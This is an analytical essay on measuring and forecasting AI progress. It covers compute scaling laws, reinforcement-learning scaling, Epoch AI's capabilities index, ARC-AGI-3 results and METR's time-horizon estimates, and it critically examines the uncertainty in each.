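If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range, it grows about 91-fold in three years. The reducible loss would then halve every three years. If better methods and data make effective compute grow 16-fold a year, the reducible loss would halve about every 20 months.

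Neither of these times comes from the training experiments, because the formula has no variable for the date. The yearly rate comes entirely from how fast compute grows.

The figure of 91 is less certain than it looks. For one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute, which is suspiciously narrow for a few hundred training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that rebuilt part of their data, disputed the confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the curve bends slightly, so small and large models give different projections. If both exponents in the formula were 0.35, halving the reducible loss would take about 52 times the compute rather than 91. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, that would shorten the wait only from 3 years to about 2.6.

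A more serious gap is that the formula doesn't show what loss corresponds to human performance. A reducible loss of 0.12 isn't enough to determine whether a model can do a radiologist's job, and Kaplan and colleagues listed the link between loss and useful tasks as an open question. To compare Chinchilla with people, Hoffmann and colleagues had to use exams such as MMLU, on which the estimated score for human experts was 89.8 percent. They also reported that 73 forecasters had, on average, expected the best model to reach 63.4 percent on MMLU by June 2023, a score Chinchilla beat more than a year early.

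### What has changed since 2022

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, and this ratio became a rule of thumb that developers now break on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterward. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on much more text.

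The power law has held up. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared a newer design with standard language models, whose loss again followed an approximate power law over the compute budgets tested. Companies also use scaling laws to judge new methods before paying for a large run. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), a post announcing a new model, describes fitting a scaling law to a series of small models and reports that the new methods matched the company's earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Better methods can therefore reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance while the relationship between the two keeps its general shape.

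Nobody has a good explanation of why loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues called the relation with compute "especially mysterious" in 2020, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that without a theory, it is hard to know when to trust the scaling laws. Moore was in a better position in 1975 because he knew what was driving the growth in components per chip.

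### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei's confidence in scaling is older than these papers. He told Patel that he still holds a view he set out in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". (He also recalled that GPT-1 had just come out, which would make it 2018.) The document covered robotics and game-playing systems as well as language models. It argued that clever new techniques matter very little, and that a few ingredients matter a lot. From memory, he listed seven:

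1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can "scale to the moon", such as predicting text or reaching a goal
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the model stable so that training doesn't break down

This has been a very good bet. However, following the list still takes much of the cleverness that it plays down, because somebody has to work out which data are good and invent an objective that keeps producing improvement. In the 2020 experiments, LSTMs, the older design, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but were worse at later ones. This is a partial counterexample, because the design of the network affected performance even though the exact shape of a Transformer didn't.

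The hypothesis also contains no quantities. It says what to increase, and leaves open how much improvement will follow.

### Does reinforcement learning scale the same way?

Patel pressed Amodei on this point. Patel said there were well-known public trends over many orders of magnitude of compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He said there was "no publicly known scaling law" for reinforcement learning (RL), and that it wasn't even clear what RL was supposed to teach.

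Amodei replied that RL is "actually just the same". Other companies had published math contest results in which a model's score was log-linear in the length of training, meaning that each tenfold increase in training added the same number of points. Anthropic saw this on "a wide variety of RL tasks". Such a trend has to end eventually, since no score can exceed 100 percent.

Amodei may have been thinking of OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1. In one of its charts, o1's accuracy on AIME, a contest for strong American high school students, rises steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning. Two months after the interview, Meta reported log-linear gains for Muse Spark on its training tasks and smooth improvement on tasks kept out of training. These results support Amodei, but companies choose which charts to publish,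 and neither post includes a fitted formula that outsiders could check. Amodei gave no figures for Anthropic's tasks.

Patel was not quite right that no law was public. Four months earlier, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had published one after using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems whose answers a computer can check. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. An S-curve fitted the results better than a power law did:

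R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the success rate after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000, which shows that RL can be predictable. But the curve has a ceiling, which was 61 percent for the best method in the main comparison. The ceiling also depended on technical details. In one experiment, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52 to 61 percent, which looks like an example of the last two items on Amodei's list. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small one with a sixth of the RL compute.

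The ceiling is therefore specific to a model, method and set of problems, and developers can raise it by changing any of these, so it is weak evidence that RL in general will stall. For the same reason, a smooth curve from one training run doesn't predict how the next model will perform. The fits also mostly leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so even the longest run covers less than a 70-fold range of compute, compared with a 100-million-fold range for Kaplan and colleagues.

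Two studies from 2026 help to explain why some researchers see log-linear gains and others see a ceiling. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess, where they had enough compute to vary both stages of training. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL to train them on puzzles, rewarding them only if every move was right. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, gains were log-linear in RL compute, and models with more pre-training gained more from each tenfold increase. But Shen and colleagues chose the log-linear formula because most of their runs were too short to reach a plateau, and an S-curve can also look straight over a short enough range.

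Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared both formulas on the same runs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted both formulas to the results, and then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a run trained only on math stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while a run trained on math and code leveled off. Predictions were fairly reliable for math and worse for coding and planning.

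Amodei's "just the same" is right in a loose sense. RL gives regular, diminishing returns, which researchers can forecast over small increases in computing power. No public RL results yet match the pre-training record, in which one simple curve holds across many orders of magnitude. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) did find power laws for the best model size and for settings such as the learning rate, which should help developers plan larger runs.

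The experiments also partly answer Patel's other question, about what RL teaches. RL seems mostly to help a model choose better among things it can already do, though it also leads to some discovery. In the chess experiments, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made the model more likely to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Cheng and colleagues found that about 13 percent of their math-trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, although the trained model used fewer different approaches overall.

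### How long can RL compute keep growing?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks the returns from RL training are poor. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's benchmark results to compare RL training with letting a finished model work longer on each answer. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much compute for answering takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. He argues that companies could make such increases only because they started with very little RL compute. Khatri and colleagues mention that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used less than 4 percent as much compute as its pre-training.

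Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that data on RL scaling are limited and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Ord's exact ratio probably deserves little weight, since it comes from one company's models, but his point about the low base is harder to dismiss. Once RL takes up a large share of training compute, it can't keep growing faster than the total. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projects that its growth will slow to about fourfold a year at that point. A tenfold increase would then take about 20 months, whereas OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, which came out within months of each other. If gains are log-linear, each 20-month period would add the same number of points to a model's score, so the score would rise linearly rather than exponentially.

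### Trillions of words

People learn from far less data than models do. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words. Someone who reads or hears 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in twenty years. Human experts still easily outscore Chinchilla on MMLU, although it was trained on several thousand times as many words.

Patel raised an objection with Amodei based on an interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes much the same case as the Big Blob of Compute, yet he is skeptical of language models. Patel paraphrased Sutton as saying that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-built practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser, though he wasn't sure Sutton would accept the paraphrase. Patel suggested that if developers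 have to build in such skills one at a time, they may be scaling the wrong thing.

Amodei agreed that there is "a genuine puzzle here" but guessed that it doesn't matter. He thinks RL is repeating the history of pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text and generalized badly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do tasks it had not been trained to do, such as roughly estimating a house's price from a list of other houses' sizes and prices. On this view, developers add an environment for practicing Excel to make the training broader, and they don't need to cover every program.

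He also thinks that comparing training with a human childhood leaves out evolution. A model starts as random numbers, while a baby's brain already has regions connected to its inputs and outputs. He suggested that training lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning. A trained model can also learn from the text it is processing, which may be up to a million tokens long. Amodei places this between long-term and short-term human learning. Patel found it confusing that companies put so much work into environments for particular programs if models can already learn as they work.

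The analogy with evolution makes models' need for so much data look less like a flaw, but it isn't evidence that more data will be enough. The analogy is also limited by the size of the human genome. Its roughly 3 billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte, so evolution can't have passed on anything like a trillion words of knowledge. It more likely passed on a very good way of learning, which is close to what models lack, according to the objection. However, Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need less text than small ones to reach the same loss, so the gap between models and people may narrow as models grow.

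The inefficiency matters most to the forecast where data are scarce. On Hoffmann's fit, halving Chinchilla's reducible loss twice would take about 200 trillion tokens. RL needs many attempts at tasks whose results can be checked, which is easy for math problems and hard for year-long projects. Amodei told Patel that he already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. The public evidence is more mixed. When Cheng and colleagues gave two models from different developers the same math training, both got better at math, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Those models are much smaller than Anthropic's, and Amodei may well be right about larger models. If he is wrong, AI could surpass nearly everyone at math and programming years before it surpasses most people at most things.

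## Benchmark scores combined into one index

Training experiments can predict a model's loss, but nobody knows what loss corresponds to human performance. Benchmarks are closer to what Amodei was talking about because they test models on tasks, and people can often take the same tests. Their main defect is that models outgrow them, usually within one to three years according to Epoch AI. To get a longer record, Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is probably the closest thing to a measurement of the curve Amodei described.

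### From 1 percent to 79 percent in eight months

In March 2026 the nonprofit ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of them. Frontier models scored under 1 percent at launch, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026).

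ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent on the standard setup by September. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both November 2026).

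These scores can't be sensibly read as a growth curve. Between March and September the best score doubled at least about six times, or once a month at the slowest. Over the next two months it rose by only a quarter, a doubling time of about six months. It can never double again, because the maximum is 100 percent. Someone who watched only this benchmark would think that progress had been extremely fast and then nearly stopped, and both impressions would come from the limits of the test. Scores near zero are just as uninformative, since a weak model and a much weaker one both get them.

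The setup also affects the score. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second setup, adapted to OpenAI's models, also preserves their hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with it, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100 percent. Even on the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected.

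The result was still an achievement, since ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people do, even when it solved a game. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. But ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove a model was AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

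### Joining the tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind the ECI. It resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics that testing agencies use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability A. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The formula for the expected score is

score = σ(s × (A − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

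The function σ is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope is steeper when the questions vary less in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

Suppose an older model takes an easy test and a hard test, and scores 73 percent on the first and 27 percent on the second. A newer model takes only the hard test and scores 73 percent. Assume that both slopes are 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73 and σ(−1) is about 0.27, the rest is simple:

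1. Set the difficulty of the easy test to 0. This is an arbitrary choice.
2. The older model scored 73 percent on it, so its ability is one unit higher, at 1.
3. The same model scored 27 percent on the hard test, so that test is one unit above the model, at 2.
4. The newer model scored 73 percent on the hard test, so its ability is 3.

The newer model is therefore two units ahead. It never took the easy test, but the formula predicts that it would score σ(3), or about 95 percent. A two-unit lead produces a gap of 46 percentage points on the hard test but only 22 on the easy test, because the newer model would get nearly every easy question right. The method corrects for this saturation, but it works only because the older model took both tests, which links them.

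In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance either. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. From these they estimated 255 numbers at once: an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. They chose the values that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit used no release dates or training compute, so the rising trend it found can't have come from an assumption that newer or larger models are better. By June 2026 the ECI drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

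### What one point is worth

In the example, adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. So would doubling every ability and difficulty and halving the slopes. The zero and the size of the unit are therefore conventions. For the ECI, Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum, and one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

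Ratios of ECI scores therefore don't measure how much more intelligent one model is than another. GPT-5 scored 46 percent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the scale that Ho and colleagues used (2.65 against 1.81), but 15 percent higher on the ECI.

Differences are more useful because the formula turns them into expected test scores. Epoch AI published the actual results in the table, from three math benchmarks, to help readers interpret an earlier version of the index. GSM8K has school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has contest problems, and FrontierMath has problems up to research level.

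| Model | Released | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Feb 2023 | 96 | 11% | – | – |
| LLaMA-65B | Feb 2023 | 112 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 137 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 144 | – | 82% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

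How much a model's test score rises with each index point depends on the test and on how well the model already does on it. GPT-4 solved nearly all the school problems but only a few of the contest problems. The 20-point rise in the index from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 came with a gain of 84 percentage points on the contest problems and 26 on FrontierMath.

Epoch AI says that in theory a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same basic shape, which is hard to check. A different shape could fit the scores about as well, but it would stretch some intervals on the scale and shrink others. That would hardly change the order of the models, but it might change how fast progress appears to be.

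The index also compresses many abilities into one number. This works fairly well because models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at the others, but the exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that recent Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite. They also thought their benchmarks probably leaned toward math and reasoning. If a developer trains a model to do well on popular benchmarks, the model's ECI will overstate its general ability.

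### A straight line that got steeper

Epoch AI's latest trend analysis uses scores as of 1 September 2026. It separates reasoning models from the rest and includes only those that beat every earlier model in their group. Thirteen reasoning models qualify, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and a straight line through their scores rises 14 points a year. None is much more than two points away from the line. The ten qualifying models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, improved by about 6 points a year.

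The trend jumped as well as changing slope. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost five points above the other line, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI took the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025, without sorting the models into groups. It fitted two connected straight lines to these scores and estimated from the data where they met. They met in April 2024, and the slope rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90 percent interval for the speedup ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The interval for the date ended in August 2024, a few weeks before the first reasoning models came out, but this doesn't rule them out as the cause. Connected lines can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump in September would pull the bend to an earlier date. The two analyses therefore probably describe the same event.

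The bend alone is not overwhelming evidence. Ho and colleagues had also found a bend in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep. This was just short of the doubling they required to call it an acceleration. When they tested their method on artificial data with perfectly steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test. It used four measures: the ECI, the length of tasks models can finish, an index of math benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. It used only early data to fit the curves, then compared how well each one predicted later results, mainly over the following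 six months.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted these three best, with the reasoning line about two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's conditions are unlike those developers train for, since a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a real change of pace would be hard to detect.

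The three measures that show a speedup overlap, so they are not independent evidence. The math index includes FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which are also in the ECI, and all three measures lean heavily on math and programming, which suit reinforcement learning especially well. Benchmark designers also want tests that separate the newest models, so harder tests in the same subjects have been added to the index. Part of the speedup may therefore come from asking reasoning models more of the questions they are best at. The gains are so large that this probably doesn't explain all of the speedup, but progress could easily have been slower in work that is hard to check.

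The faster rate may not last, because companies began scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low base. The ECI had shown no sign of a slowdown by June 2026, 21 months after the faster rate began.

### The scores since June

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on this measure in June 2026. In Epoch AI's September data, no model released by mid-August had beaten that score, though the trend line had reached 164.5 by then.

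The top score then jumped in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly reached 174. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2 as roughly level with it. Epoch AI's trend line from September projects about 168.3 for 19 November, with a 90 percent interval of 164.7 to 174.4. A score of 174 is just inside that interval and about five months ahead of the trend. Since Claude Fable 5, the top score has risen at almost twice the usual rate.

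This fits Amodei's remark in September that AI had sped up drastically since about the summer, though he may have been thinking of models that were not yet public. It doesn't establish a new trend, because top models' scores are typically uncertain by about three points either way. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as results come in, so an old model's score can change. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 152.0 in the earlier analysis to 153.3 in September.

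### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic had reported a similar jump on its own version of the index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the test report it published when it announced the model. Anthropic combined Epoch AI's data with its internal results to cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them not public. Few tests connect the two sets of data, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

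To see whether progress had sped up, Anthropic took its best model at each date and fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. It then divided the later slope by the earlier slope. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models marked the break.

Such a wide range reflects how little data there was. If the break is at Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview, the later line joins two models released about two months apart, so its slope reflects a single jump in score. Mythos Preview's score was also very uncertain. The index was built to get around saturation, but it still needs hard tests, and most of its benchmarks were too easy for this model.

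Anthropic had a particular reason to ask what caused the bend. One threshold in its safety policy concerns AI that speeds up the company's own progress enough to fit two years of it into one. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, and offered four arguments:

- The people responsible for the advances said in interviews that they had made them without much help from AI.
- Any help would have come from earlier models, since the slope measures progress up to Mythos Preview and not what Mythos Preview made possible.
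- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs compute, so Anthropic calculated that overall progress would speed up less than twofold.
- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic acknowledges that they are also the evidence it can least support in public, because the research details are sensitive. The company also has an obvious interest in the answer. Even so, an unusually good year of research can produce an unusually good model, and that is enough to explain a single data point above the trend line.

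Mythos Preview looks more like a single jump than the start of a faster pace. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and in the system card for Opus 4.7 it fitted a line of 13.6 points a year through its best models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above this line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. This is only weak evidence of a return to the earlier pace, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and so never became the new frontier. Epoch AI's public data leave out Mythos Preview but also suggest a return to the earlier pace, since Claude Fable 5 was only half a point above the trend two months later.

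### Points and percentages

A straight line on the ECI means that models gain the same number of points every year. Percentages of an ECI score have no meaning, so the index can't confirm that intelligence is doubling at regular intervals.

The index can show whether the yearly gains are themselves growing by a constant factor, because that comparison doesn't require the scale to have a zero point. Epoch AI's April study included a curve with gains that grow this way, but the two straight lines predicted later ECI scores better. The same progress might still be exponential in another unit, such as the length of tasks that models can finish. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of that length.

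The record is also too short to cover Amodei's ten-year period. Epoch AI's extended data start in December 2021 because it found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020. The rate of improvement roughly doubled over the years covered. This agrees with Amodei's view that simple extrapolation is too cautious, but it differs from the steady pace that made Moore's law useful for planning.

His forecast doesn't depend on exponential growth, because the date can also be predicted from a linear trend if the human threshold, H, is known. If models gain 14 points a year from a score of 174, they will reach H in (H − 174)/14 years. That is a little under two years for a threshold of 200 and four years for a threshold of 230.

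Epoch AI fits the index only to models, however, and it is unclear where a person would rank on it. Ordinary people can solve the ARC-AGI-3 games that every frontier model failed in March 2026, but most would score close to zero on FrontierMath, where GPT-5 reached 27 percent in summer 2025. Because the scale is fitted to the strengths and weaknesses of language models, a typical person's position on it would depend mainly on which tests that person took.

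## Tasks timed against human experts

It isn't obvious where a person would score on Epoch AI's index. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled human takes to finish it. It rates each model by the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and calls this length the model's time horizon.

METR's time horizon is the closest thing anyone has to a Moore's law for capability. It measures what models can do by how many minutes or hours the tasks take human experts, and it has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Unlike a transistor count, though, a time horizon is a statistical estimate, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out. Its value depends on which tasks METR includes and which formula it fits to the results.

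### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues began with 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps in a programmer's day, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and take 1 to 30 seconds. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs on a graphics chip, with the goal of making it 30 times as fast. A program scores every answer.

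METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

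People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts, or about half, at tasks longer than a minute. A lead author later wrote for METR that the team left out the failures because many had nothing to do with the difficulty of the task. Still, a model that succeeds half the time is not obviously doing worse than the people METR compares it with.

Kwa and colleagues then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

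p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, and σ is the same S-curve that Epoch AI uses for its index. For each model, the fit finds β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, whereas Epoch AI has to infer a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores.

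A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model can work on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so the model won't succeed half the time on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the current estimates, lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

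### From two seconds to twelve hours

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and its o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR published its estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, the day after Amodei's speech. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours.

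Twelve hours is 21,600 times as long as two seconds, or about 14.4 doublings. Over seven years, that is one doubling every 5.8 months. This check is crude because it uses only two models, and METR measured them with different versions of its tasks, but the result agrees fairly well with the fitted trend.

The result also changes little if the estimates at either end of the record are far off. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be 6.4 months at the bottom of that interval and 5.0 months at the top. METR's lead author makes the same point about the start of the record, saying it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Over so many doublings, an error of a factor of two or three changes the slope very little.

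*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this more thoroughly by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the horizons changed much more. Nguyen and Fithian also re-estimated the horizons and don't dispute the exponential growth. They note that METR's formula doesn't use release dates, so it can't have built the trend into the results.

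This is good evidence that AI's ability to do software tasks grew exponentially for seven years. It doesn't cover the start of the decade Amodei described, and software is only one kind of work, though an economically important one.

### How solid is twelve hours?

The estimate for any single model is much less certain than the trend. Aigazine reported that the original interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 hours to nearly 98 hours.

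The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1, a new version released in January 2026, raised the total number of tasks to 228. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the number that take eight hours or more at 31, up from 14. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model can do most of the hardest tasks, few remain that can show where its limit is. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

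The choice of formula matters more for the same reason. In a March 2026 research note, METR explained that its earlier mistake was a mathematical penalty on steep curves, which made each model's success rate appear to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. For strong models, the flatter curve reached 50 percent at a longer task length, which overstated the horizon. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

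The corrected formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a one-minute task, but real models occasionally do. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which again lengthens the 50 percent horizon. METR showed this by recalculating the horizon for Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's results were now strictly better.

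Another check left out the 15 percent or so of tasks that are public, in case models had learned them in training. This made little difference for most models, but it cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks. METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how sensitive the horizon estimate is to a handful of tasks, since Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few public machine-learning problems.

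The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest ratings are therefore probably rated too high. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It warned against relying on the exact results.

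| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| First published, 20 February | about 14 h 30 min |
| Corrected, 3 March | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h |
| Adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy human times | 5 h 20 min |

Most of these changes shorten the horizon, but ErnestScribbler found that one reasonable change, counting people's failed attempts as evidence about how long a task takes, lengthens it by 28 to 47 percent.

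This is tolerable for a forecast of when AI reaches some level. The lowest figure in the table is a little under half of the corrected one, so it would put Opus 4.6 slightly more than one doubling behind, or four to eight months depending on the doubling time. An error in the growth rate distorts the forecast much more, because it adds up with every doubling.

The choice of success rate makes a bigger difference. Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was only about 1 hour and 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. In the original study, the gap was a factor of four to six, and the two horizons grew at almost the same rate (the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days), so a stricter standard delays the trend but barely slows it. Some work needs a success rate far above 80 percent. The study's lead author estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks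 at each length, with hardly any faulty ones, and no such collection exists.

### Exponential or something else

METR found that exponential growth fitted the data on models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. Linear growth would add the same number of minutes each year, and hyperbolic growth would reach infinity on a set date.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes when it came out in March 2023, which fits steady doubling much better than linear growth. Steady doubling from GPT-2 to o3 would have given GPT-4 a horizon of about 7 minutes. Linear growth between the same two models would have added about a minute and a half every month, giving GPT-4 a horizon of more than an hour.

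METR also rejected a logistic curve, or S-curve, because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and when only the rising part of an S-curve is visible, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of its ceiling. This is a sound reason not to publish a ceiling, but it is weaker evidence about future growth, because any S-curve would look this way until it began to bend.

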